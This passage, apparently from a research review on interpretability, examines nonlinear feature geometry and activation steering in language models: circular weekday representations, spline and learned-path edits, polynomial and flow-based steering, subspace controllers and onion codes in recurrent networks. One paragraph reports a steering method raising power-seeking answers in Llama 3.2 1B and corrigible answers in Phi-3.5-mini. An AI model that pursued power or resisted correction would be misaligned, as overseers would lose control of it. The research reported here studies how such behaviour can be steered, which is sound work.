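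However, a curve can pass through any seven points in any order. If the answers were seven fruits, replacing the activation just before the answer with the average "apple" activation would probably make the model answer "apple", even if the fruits have no natural order. Moving along a spline through the seven centroids in an arbitrary order would then change the answer from apple to pear by way of the fruits between them on the spline. All these answers would count as normal under an output curve drawn in the same order. So neither the orderly transitions nor the low energy is evidence that the days form a circle. The problem is extreme when the answers are ages, since a path from 36 to 91 passes 54 other centroids in only 50 steps.

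Reaching the target is not evidence for the curve either, because both paths end at the same centroid. Only the stretches between neighbouring centroids test the curve's shape, and there a smooth curve hardly differs from straight segments. In the ideal circle, straight segments between neighbouring days form a heptagon whose sides stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. The energy results show that passing through the intermediate centroids works better than skipping them, but they cannot distinguish a smooth curve from straight segments joining those centroids.

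The calendar order has separate support. For the two loops, the order of the centroids came from their angles, not the calendar. Gupta and colleagues also checked, for their own weekday curves, that the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids follows the calendar. Seven points allow 360 tours, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A direct test of the curve would fit it to the six days other than Wednesday, then write the point it predicts for Wednesday into the activations. The test might well fail, because if each day has a substantial direction of its own, the other six centroids contain no information about Wednesday's direction.

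### Distances along the two curves

Before making any edits, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The researchers concluded that the two curves have approximately the same geometry, apart from scale.

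Random points would give a similar result. If 91 points drawn from a normal distribution in 64 dimensions are joined by straight segments in an arbitrary order, the segments have nearly the same length, varying by about 9%, so the distance along the chain between two points is almost proportional to the number of steps between them. The same would hold for a second chain through 91 other random points, and distances along the two chains would correlate at above 0.99. Straight-line distances within either set would hardly correlate with distances along the chains. Almost any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order should therefore give high correlations like those for letters and ages.

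### Working back from the outputs

In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used gradient-based optimisation to find a path of activations that would produce those outputs. They call this path the pullback. The search adjusted ten control points in the first 32 of the 64 coordinates, or 320 free numbers for each pair of days. It began on the straight line between the two centroids, and its objective did not include the activation curve.

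The optimised paths bent towards the activation curve. An $R^2$ measures how closely a path follows the curve, and equals 1 when every point of the path lies on it. For weekdays, $R^2$ was 0.77 for the optimised paths and 0.42 for the straight line. The corresponding values were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

The objections above weaken this result less than they weaken the energy results. One path came from activations and the other from intervention outcomes, and the two could have differed considerably. The 20 target outputs for weekdays contain only 140 independent numbers, so they left much of the search unconstrained.

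The two paths are still not fully independent. The targets pass through the average outputs for each day, and the centroids are averages over the same questions, so writing in the centroids in order was already close to a solution. The search also started nearby. The $R^2$ does not measure movement outside the few dimensions in which the curve varies. For every task except weekdays, the researchers added a small penalty on unusual norms to keep the search from settling on solutions with very large activations. Activations far from the curve can evidently produce much the same outputs, so the curve is near one set of solutions among several. Starting the search from random points would show how much the agreement depends on where the search begins.

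### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three paths as shortest paths, each under a different measure of distance in activation space. A metric $G$ assigns a matrix $G(h)$ to every point $h$, and a very short step $\delta$ from $h$ has length $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} G(h)\,\delta}$. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps.

| Path | Metric | What makes a step costly |
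|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $G_I = I$ | Only its length |
| Fitted curve | $G_E(h) = \big(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I$ | A lack of normal activations nearby |
| Pullback | $G_F(h) = J^{\top} g J + \epsilon I$ | A large change in the output |

In the second metric, $e^{-E(h)}$ represents how densely normal activations fill the space around $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. In the third, $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, $g$ measures distance between outputs, and $\epsilon$ gives a small length to movements that leave the output unchanged. The researchers hypothesize that the second and third metrics lead to roughly the same paths.

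The experiments used the spline instead of computing shortest paths under the density metric. The two may differ if normal activations form separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays in web text. A density metric would favor a path through the Tuesday and Wednesday clusters, but in the empty gaps it would not favor an arc over a straight segment. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rely only on the weaker assumption that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from the region of normal runs, whatever the shape of that region. The bad results in the middle of straight lines support this assumption and can be explained without a curve.

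### Surfaces and a model that predicts video

The same method works with surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 25 unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", on a five-by-five grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring squares. Language models can learn which words are neighbours from the walk alone, and their activations take on the layout of the grid. The researchers fitted a thin plate spline, the surface that passes through all 25 centroids with the least bending, and used the true grid positions as its coordinates.

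Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. Moving in a straight line again made the predictions jump. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave similar results. The researchers made up these layouts, so the model could not have memorised them in training, and the geometry of the centroids is therefore more impressive than it is for weekdays. The control along each coordinate is less impressive because the surface was fitted using the true layout, so a path along one row passes through that row's centroids, just as the weekday curve passes through Tuesday's.

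In Llama 3.1 70B, a second dimension appeared for weekdays when the researchers grouped the questions by the size of the number to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed a circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Moving around a circle kept the days in order, and the answers were less certain on the circles for larger numbers.

The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. The network predicts the next video frame from the previous one and the driver's action. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the researchers fitted a curve through the average encodings at 100 positions of the car. When they moved an encoding along this curve, the decoded frames showed the car driving smoothly uphill. When they moved it along a straight line instead, the car became blurred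 or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end.

The decoded frames are good evidence because the rest of the network produced them. The accompanying numbers are much weaker evidence. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.996, against 0.06 for straight lines, and the reverse test cut the average distance to the curve from 2.22 to 0.29. But in both tests, the researchers calculated the "output", a probability for each position, from the distances between the encoding and points on the activation curve. An optimiser that matches those distances has to return to the curve, whatever the rest of the network does.

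### The same questions in an early layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment with the same kind of questions but edited two places in the model. At the last token in layer 28, moving along the curve changed the output smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. At the token for the starting day in layer 2, the output changed in steps from day to day, as it had in their other sentences. There, the model was 3.56 times as sensitive to small movements along the curve at points between days as at the days themselves.

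Edits at the two places also work at different depths. Editing the starting day produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22. Editing the last token had no effect before layer 18 but produced the right answer 83% of the time by layer 31.

A smooth response at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents days continuously, because few layers remain and any gradual change in the activation will tend to produce a gradual change in the probabilities. An early edit is a harder test, since more layers follow that can pull the activation back towards the nearest day. Excluding the seven weekday tokens from the output made the steps smaller but did not remove them, so they are not simply a result of the model having separate tokens to choose from.

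A point between two days could still represent uncertainty about which day is right. To test this, Gupta and colleagues used sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the activation at the end of the sentence stayed at roughly the angle of one of the two days and moved inwards. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 times that of the fitted circle. The model can therefore encode uncertainty by moving activations towards the centre, as straight-line interpolation between days also does. This means that some of the model's own activations lie inside the circle, although none of these averages came near 0.22, the relative radius of the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday on an ideal circle.

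### Beliefs about a distribution

Weekdays are a hard case for a continuous curve because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a quantity that can vary smoothly, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the centroids for nine means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

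The researchers then moved activations from the centroid for 300 towards the centroid for 700. Along a straight line, the predictions had become much more spread out by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Along a spline through the centroids, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

As with the weekdays, curvature alone does not explain why the straight line fails. If the logits were a linear function of the activation, the midpoint would have the average of the two sets of logits. The logits of a normal distribution form a parabola. Averaging two equally wide parabolas centred at 300 and 700 gives one of the same width centred at 500, so the standard deviation would still be 100. The extra spread must come from nonlinear steps after the edit or from logits that are not quite parabolas, perhaps because the model gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution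 would.

The mean of 500 was one of the nine values used to fit the spline, so testing there only checked whether the spline reproduced a centroid. A mean of 525 would have tested the curve between centroids, and its correct output is known, unlike that of a point between Monday and Tuesday.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that a path along the curve is not always the natural one. Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So without an intervention, the model passes through a broad distribution on its way from 300 to 700. The spline better imitates a model that has seen numbers around 500 all along, but not one that is changing its estimate.

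The researchers also tried steering with probes trained to read the mean from the activation. Steering along a single probe direction again distorted the spread. Following a smooth path through the probe directions kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. This result illustrates in practice the weakness of the circular probe of Engels and colleagues, which also changes activations along directions chosen for reading them.

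An experimenter who wants to set two variables together needs to fit a surface to data that covers both, because fitting a separate curve for each is not enough. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict the centroids for new combinations, but the predictions did not match the real centroids.

### Counting characters in a line

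*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe can predict this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the activation centroids for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these centroids.

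To change the count from $c$ to $c'$, the researchers shifted the activation by the difference between two centroids:

$$h' = h - \mu_c + \mu_{c'}$$

The researchers applied this at the last two tokens of a prompt, in three adjacent early layers. The prompt's last line had 42 characters, and changing the count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Shifting only the six coordinates was enough to produce this effect. When they instead deleted the subspace, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

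These edits are good evidence that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, but they could have been made without the curve. Every count is a whole number with its own centroid, so no edit required a point between centroids.

The paper's evidence for the curve comes from the model's weights. Line widths lie on a second curve, and one attention head compares the line's width with the current count. In the activations, the count and width vectors are not closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's weight matrices transform them, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A linear map within six dimensions has only 36 entries, far too few to line up a hundred unrelated pairs of vectors at a constant offset. The model's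 computation therefore depends on how the counts are arranged along the curve. Edits that write in one centroid at a time could not have shown this.

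## Nonlinear coordinates learned by a network

A network can learn a curve, or a whole edit, with less help from the experimenter than Wurgaft and colleagues' spline needs. The risk is that the network is too flexible, like the RevNet alignment maps that could match an algorithm even to networks with random weights. Researchers designed most of the methods in this section to steer models, which a method can do well without showing how the model encodes anything.

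### Learning a distance between activations

Oozeer and colleagues replace the spline with a geometry-aware autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into a few numbers while preserving chosen distances between them. They used the same four tasks, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays they collected 1,029 activations, from 49 questions in 21 phrasings each. Their distance between two activations depends on how much the model's answers differ:

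$$d_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big\|\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p_j}\big\|$$

Here $p_i$ lists the probabilities of the seven weekdays and of everything else. An encoder maps each activation from 4,096 numbers to seven and is trained to make the distances between encodings match $d_{ij}$.

To get from one centroid to another, the researchers place 49 points on the straight line between them. An optimiser then moves the points to shorten the path's length,

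$$L = \sum_k \sqrt{\|J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\|^2 + \epsilon\,\|\Delta_k\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the step from point $\pi_k$ to the next, $J$ contains the encoder's derivatives and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A step counts as long if it changes the encoding a lot. Each point on the finished path then replaces the whole activation in a run.

The fit uses activations labelled with the model's own answer probabilities, and no edited runs. The encoder has about 2.3 million weights according to the layer sizes in the paper's main text, or 4.9 million according to its appendix, which is a lot for 49 distinct questions. The baselines were a straight line and a labelled spline, and the table shows the better result of the two. Energy in the table measures how far the outputs along a path stray from normal ones.

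| Task | Energy, learned path | Energy, baseline | Target's final probability, learned path | Target's final probability, baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 | 0.101 | 20% | 5% |
| Months | 0.046 | 0.112 | 47% | 13% |
| Letters | 0.035 | 0.023 | 7% | 6% |
| Ages | 0.531 | 0.188 | 79% | 14% |

The last two columns do not measure the learned geometry, because every path for a given pair ends at the same centroid and the optimiser cannot move the endpoints. The methods differ in these columns only because the learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the baselines replace 64 principal components and leave the rest unchanged. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like. They did not test a straight line that replaces the whole activation, so how much of the activation each method replaces may also explain the energy results.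 The baselines also performed surprisingly poorly. Fewer than 5% of their points made any weekday the most probable token, and the spline was no better than the line on weekdays, although Wurgaft and colleagues had found a large difference.

For weekdays, the researchers also used derivatives of the model's outputs to compute the distance that the encoder is meant to approximate. The paths found with the two methods differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, which the researchers took as evidence that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

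Another 22 encoders worked within the 64 principal components, some of them trained on activations alone. All 22 gave almost exactly the same energy as the straight line, including one that had learned its target distances fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69.

### Polynomial coordinates

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler learned map, polynomial kernel principal component analysis. It works like ordinary principal component analysis but first adds products of the activation's entries. For an activation with two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a polynomial of degree two adds $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The squared radius of a circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, is then a linear function of the new coordinates.

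The method keeps 20 components. It averages the coordinates of activations that show a behaviour and of those that do not, and takes the direction $z$ from one average to the other. At each generated token, it computes the activation's coordinates $\phi(h)$, moves them a distance $\alpha$ along $z$, and maps both the old and new coordinates back with an approximate inverse $\psi$:

$$h' = h + \psi\big(\phi(h) + \alpha z\big) - \psi\big(\phi(h)\big)$$

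Anything the 20 coordinates don't capture stays in the activation. A straight step in the coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space, and the path's size and direction depend on where it starts.

The researchers again fitted the map to labelled activations. They used at most 2,000, which gives up to 40,000 coefficients, and chose the polynomial's degree by how well the map reconstructed activations. However, they used intervention outcomes to choose the strength $\alpha$, trying many values and reporting the largest effect.

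The baseline added the difference between the two class averages to the activation. In Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the baseline. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of corrigible answers, those that accept correction by humans, by 93 points, against 2 for the baseline. In Llama, it did worse than the baseline on corrigibility (17 against 21), humour (28 against 55) and rudeness (26 against 86). A judge model scored humour and rudeness out of 100.

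These comparisons depend on the range of strengths tested, because a step of size 1 covers different distances in polynomial coordinates and in activation space. A test on artificial data by Raval and colleagues has a related problem. They placed points on spheres of radius $10/\kappa$ and found that linear edits failed when the curvature $\kappa$ was high. But as $\kappa$ rose from 0.1 to 20, the radius shrank by a factor of 200 while the range of step sizes stayed the same, so the linear edits may have failed simply because they overshot.

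The paper's direct evidence for curvature is also weak. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations and divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their encodings. They took ratios well above 1 as evidence of curvature. However, the path length is in units of activation space and the straight-line distance is in units of the encoding, so a flat decoder that multiplied every encoding by ten would give a ratio of 10.

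### Learning the whole edit

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop fixed coordinates altogether. They train a network $v$ that takes an activation, a time $t$ and a written description $c$ of a concept, and outputs a direction in which to move. The edit takes $N$ steps over a total time $T$:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

The standard version takes three steps at every token, then puts the final activation back into the model. A larger $T$ makes the edit stronger. Training adjusts $v$ to make the edited model more likely to produce example texts that show the concept, so $v$ is fitted to intervention outcomes. A second term in the training objective penalises $v$ for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts at the last step.

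This network has 97.6 million parameters for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for Gemma 2 9B. In effect, it is an extra transformer layer that the model runs three times. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and tested it on concepts not used in training. A judge model gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the table gives their harmonic mean.

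| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-based steering | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, a network that outputs one steering vector | 0.608 | 0.934 |

This works well for steering. Jin and colleagues also argue that it provides evidence about activation space, because the learned paths bend. With ten steps, the late steps point in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), while the early steps point in different directions from the late ones (cosine similarity below 0.25). Paths for different concepts start out together and then separate.

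The training objective could produce this shape by itself. The penalty applies only to the last step, so it pushes the ends of the paths apart but lets the beginnings coincide. The model also never receives the intermediate activations of a path. Training used random values of $T$ between 0.5 and 2, which indirectly constrains the later part of a long path but puts little constraint on the part before 0.5. A version trained with a single step scored 0.837, lower than the standard version but still above prompting. The extra steps may have helped because they make the network deeper, regardless of the shape of activation space.

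An edit this flexible would be nearly useless for testing whether the model represents weekdays as a circle. Given the description "the starting day is Thursday" and the right example answers, the network could use its own attention to read "Two" from earlier in the prompt, compute "Saturday" and write it into the activation. The edit would succeed even if the model had no such circle.

### A controller inside a tested subspace

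Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, allow much less freedom. They first look for a linear subspace that passes an interchange test, then add a learned controller that can write only inside it. They chose a linear map because of Sutter and colleagues' result.

Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. The variable to locate is the position of the correct option. The experimenter lists the possible answers in order and states that a swap should give the base question the source question's position. The unedited model supplies a reading $q$, its probabilities for the four options rescaled to sum to 1, so the method does not require an algorithm for finding the answer or a list of correct answers.

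Training then finds a subspace, given by a matrix $A$ with perpendicular rows of length 1. The edit is the same swap as in distributed alignment search (DAS), but DAS trains the edited model to give the answer that an algorithm predicts, while this method trains it to match the source run's own reading. The difference matters when the model is wrong, as Llama often is about weekdays. Muratore and Mathis looked at 111 swaps on science questions where Gemma 2 2B answers the source question incorrectly. The edited model gave the source run's answer in 86% of them, compared with 72% when training had used the correct answers.

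The controller can then set the variable without a source prompt. It compares a requested reading $q^*$ with the current one:

$$\zeta = G\,\big[\mathrm{lo}(q^*) - \mathrm{lo}(q)\big], \qquad h' = h + A^{\top}\zeta$$

Here $\mathrm{lo}(q)$ lists the logarithm of the ratio of each option's probability to the last option's. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.05 each, $\mathrm{lo}(q)$ is (0, 2.64, 0). Requesting the fourth position with the same confidence makes the bracket (−2.64, −5.28, −2.64), and the learned matrix $G$ turns these three numbers into a movement within the subspace. If the request matches the current reading, the bracket is zero and the edit changes nothing.

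In Gemma 2 2B, the subspace for this variable has 16 dimensions out of 2,304. Specifying it takes 36,608 free parameters, and $G$ adds only 48. Both are fitted to intervention outcomes.

Muratore and Mathis tested the subspaces on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For the position variable in multiple-choice questions, the best layer reached an IIA of 92% in Gemma 2 2B, 91% in Llama 3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. DAS reached 93%, 91% and 100%, and a random subspace reached 33%. For the carry in two-digit addition, the new method scored 46% in Gemma and 64% in Llama, while DAS scored 35% and 65%. The new method did worse than DAS on RAVEL, where an edit has to change one attribute of a city without changing the others. With equal training at one site in Gemma, the new method scored 90.2% and DAS scored 91.7%.

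The controller produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time on held-out multiple-choice questions. It succeeded only 63.7% of the time on the carry, where chance is 50%. When Muratore and Mathis compared only the two possible sums, with and without the carry, the edited model gave the requested sum the higher probability 93% of the time. But the edit had moved so much probability to other numbers that the two sums had a combined probability of only about 0.29.

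These control results come from training the subspace and the controller together. When the researchers instead froze the subspace before training the controller, success on the multiple-choice questions, counting only the four listed options, was about 90%, compared with 97.5% for joint training.

### What each restriction rules out

| Method | Fit source | Learned parameters | What an edit can change |
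|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | Activations, with the model's own outputs as labels | 2.3 or 4.9 million in the encoder | The whole activation at one token |
| Raval and colleagues | Activations with labels | Up to 40,000 coefficients | The activation at each generated token, through 20 coordinates |
| Jin and colleagues | Intervention outcomes | 97.6 or 255 million | The whole activation at every token |
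| Muratore and Mathis | Intervention outcomes | 36,656 for the position variable in Gemma | 16 dimensions at one token |

A low-dimensional bottleneck prevents a reasonably smooth map from succeeding by copying the entire source activation. Only a limit on how sharply the map can vary rules out a lookup table like the one for the network with four possible inputs, which numbered them all with one coordinate. The bottleneck also has to restrict the edit itself. It does not do so in the method of Oozeer and colleagues, where the seven-number encoding only measures the length of a path and the edit still writes 4,096 numbers.

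A map trained only on activations cannot learn to select states because they produce the desired answer, as the lookup table did. It can still capture properties that later layers do not use. Its coordinates can also bend almost arbitrarily, because a flexible decoder can undo the bending and reconstruct the activations just as well. A curve in learned coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the feature is curved.

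Confining the edit to a tested subspace stops a controller from writing the answer somewhere unrelated to the variable. But the test uses intervention outcomes, and Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that more than one subspace may pass it, or that a subspace may change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable. The controller may also write states inside the subspace that never occur in normal runs. Muratore and Mathis limit the length of the edit, but for multiple-choice questions they based the limit on distances between whole activations. At the addition site, such distances were 1.8 times as large as distances within the subspace, so the multiple-choice limit is probably loose.

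The no-change condition rules out a fixed edit that pushes every activation towards the same answer, even when the model is already giving that answer. It does not constrain the result of any other request. The lookup table satisfied a similar condition and still matched the wrong algorithm. Curveball steering meets only a weaker condition, because its edit vanishes when $\alpha$ is zero but for any other $\alpha$ still pushes an activation that already shows the behaviour.

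### Control and encoding

A high AxBench score shows that an edit produces the desired text, but not whether the model encodes the concept as a direction, as a curve or at all. Muratore and Mathis provide a direct comparison between control and the interchange test. They put the same kind of controller into other 16-dimensional subspaces and repeated the multiple-choice requests. Control succeeded 81.7% of the time in a DAS subspace and 83.9% in one from principal component analysis, which was not trained to pass an interchange test. In a random subspace it succeeded 34.2% of the time. Successful control therefore needs directions that carry relevant information, but it does not show that the subspace isolates the variable. Training for control raised control success by 7.9 points but lowered accuracy on the interchange test (IIA) by 1.9.

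In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis took subspaces trained on questions labelled with capital letters and used them, without retraining, on questions with other labels. When both questions used lowercase letters, every swap gave the source's position. Swaps from questions labelled with digits into the original questions worked 92–96% of the time. So this part of the activation stores the option's position in a form that does not depend on the label.

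When the base question had digit labels, however, the model's answer followed the source only 45–49% of the time, compared with about 32% with no edit. The model answers 95% of such questions correctly, so it probably also gets the position from somewhere outside the subspace.

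## Magnitude-coded features: onion and spiral representations

The edits described so far all overwrite the part of activation space that holds a feature, such as a plane, a curve or a 16-dimensional block, but a magnitude code has no such part. Csordás and colleagues found a magnitude code in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat a list of random tokens. In this code, all positions share the same directions, and the first token has the largest scale.

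### A list stored in three numbers

Suppose there are only three tokens, a, b and c, and each has its own axis. The list has three positions, with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. To store a list, the network multiplies each token's vector by the scale for its position and adds up the results, so (a, b, c) becomes

$$1\cdot(1,0,0) + 0.1\cdot(0,1,0) + 0.01\cdot(0,0,1) = (1,\ 0.1,\ 0.01)$$

To change the second token from b to c, we add 0.1 × (0, −1, 1), the difference between their vectors at the scale for position 2. The result is (1, 0, 0.11), where the third entry contains two copies of c, one at scale 0.1 and one at 0.01.

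The decoder reads the list back one token at a time. The largest entry of (1, 0, 0.11) belongs to a, so the first token is a. Subtracting a at scale 1 leaves (0, 0, 0.11), so the second token is c. Subtracting c at scale 0.1 leaves (0, 0, 0.01), so the third token is also c. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

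No direction in this space encodes only the second token. A linear readout gives each axis a weight, so its value for a list $(t_1, t_2, t_3)$ is $w_{t_1} + 0.1\,w_{t_2} + 0.01\,w_{t_3}$. It can ignore the first token only if all three weights are equal, and then it ignores the second token too. Swaps fail for the same reason, because copying the third coordinate from a list that starts with c also copies the 1 from its first position, along with any contribution from its second. The second token can still be recovered from the tenths digit of each coordinate, which shows whether that coordinate's token is in position 2, but extracting a digit is not a linear operation.

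### How a gated network adds and removes layers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, its hidden state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is a candidate state, which the network computes from the new token and the old state. The gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each channel (entry of the state). A value of 1 replaces the channel's old value with the candidate value, and a value of 0 keeps the old value.

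If the gates close gradually, the tokens end up at different scales. For example, suppose the gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in every channel, and each candidate is the token's vector. The first token enters at full size, and the next two updates shrink it to 1 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The second token ends up at 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the third at 0.01.

To repeat the list, the network outputs the token that dominates the state and then receives that token as its next input. This feedback, called autoregressive decoding, identifies which layer to remove. To show that the scheme works, Csordás and colleagues built a toy network in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before. Any ratio below 0.5 keeps each token larger than all the later ones combined. When the repeat phase starts, the toy network resets its scale to −1, so it subtracts each returned token at the scale used to store it. All five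 trained copies repeated their lists perfectly.

Numerical precision limits how long such a list can be. With a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0007. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a single channel could not hold both a 1 and the ninth token. The GRUs still learned onion codes easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this may be because many channels hold redundant copies.

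### Three hypotheses about the repeat task

In the main experiment, each list had one to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The researchers trained GRUs with between 48 and 1,024 channels on a million lists. GRUs of the two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of new lists without error, and the larger ones repeated all of them.

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. The test used a version of DAS that learns which rotated coordinates belong to each position, as well as the rotation itself. It learns this assignment because a network might use more coordinates for the first position, which is always occupied, than for the ninth, which is often empty. The method worked for networks with 512 channels or more.

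For the remaining networks, the hypothesis was that they store pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network with feedback could use such pairs to repeat a list, since after outputting b it could look for the pair that starts with b and output the second token. If b occurs twice, the network would need some further mechanism. Because each token in the middle of a list belongs to two pairs, changing it means swapping two subspaces. The pair hypothesis explained the networks with 256 channels and partly explained those with 128, but it failed for the two smallest sizes.

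The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, different channels closed sharply at different positions, so each kept a particular token. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed slowly and together, as they would if the network encoded position by magnitude.

### The onion edit

To replace the token at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues add a scaled difference between two learned token vectors:

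$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The table $E$ holds one vector per token, which the researchers learn from scratch. The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ have one entry per channel, and the power applies to each entry separately. Setting $g = 10$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and both $\beta$ and $b$ to zero gives the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01 from the toy example.

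The edit only adds a vector, but the alignment map behind it is nonlinear. That map peels the state to find the tokens, replaces each with its learned vector, and keeps the rest of the state as a separate block. Csordás and colleagues prove that swapping the $j$-th vector between two runs and mapping back gives exactly the formula above, because all the other terms cancel. The edit can therefore transfer only the identity of one token from the source run. However, the experimenter specifies which token to remove, whereas a linear swap has to determine it from the activation.

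The table gives the share of edited runs in which the network output the whole list correctly, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Edit | 48 channels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

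The single-position test is harder than the other two because it swaps about half of the positions at once, while the others change one token at a time. This difference cannot explain the gap at 64 channels, where the pair edit also changes a single token and still succeeds in only 1% of runs. An onion edit that did nothing would succeed in at most about 3% of runs, those where the randomly chosen new token is the same as the old one.

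When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 as a control, accuracy fell to 21%. The scale in this control is $j + g + b$, which still changes with position. Because $E$ can stretch or flip each channel, the control in effect allows any scale that rises or falls linearly. It lacks the exponential term, and the result suggests that the small networks need scales that shrink by a roughly constant factor.

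### Probes, and networks without feedback

If the small networks use an onion code, a decoder should fail to read all positions at once. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the final state of networks with 64 channels. They also trained a second set of networks that received only a blank token at each step of the repeat phase. Because these networks don't receive their previous outputs, they cannot use them to peel off layers.

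| Probe, 64 channels | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The onion probe follows the peeling procedure. It classifies the strongest token, subtracts that token's learned vector at the scale for its position, and repeats. It works almost perfectly on the networks with feedback, while a linear probe fails almost completely.

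The results in the right-hand column also weaken one explanation for why the onion code appears. Csordás and colleagues argue that a linear code would need to distinguish about 300 combinations of token and position in a 64-dimensional space, while an onion code needs only 30 directions. But networks of the same size without feedback learn a code that a linear probe can mostly read, and they repeat their lists perfectly. So having 64 channels makes a linear code difficult but not impossible, and feedback gives the network an alternative. The size limit seems to matter more at 48 channels, where the networks without feedback no longer performed well.

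Repeating the interventions on the networks without feedback gave these results:

| Edit, networks without feedback | 48 channels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
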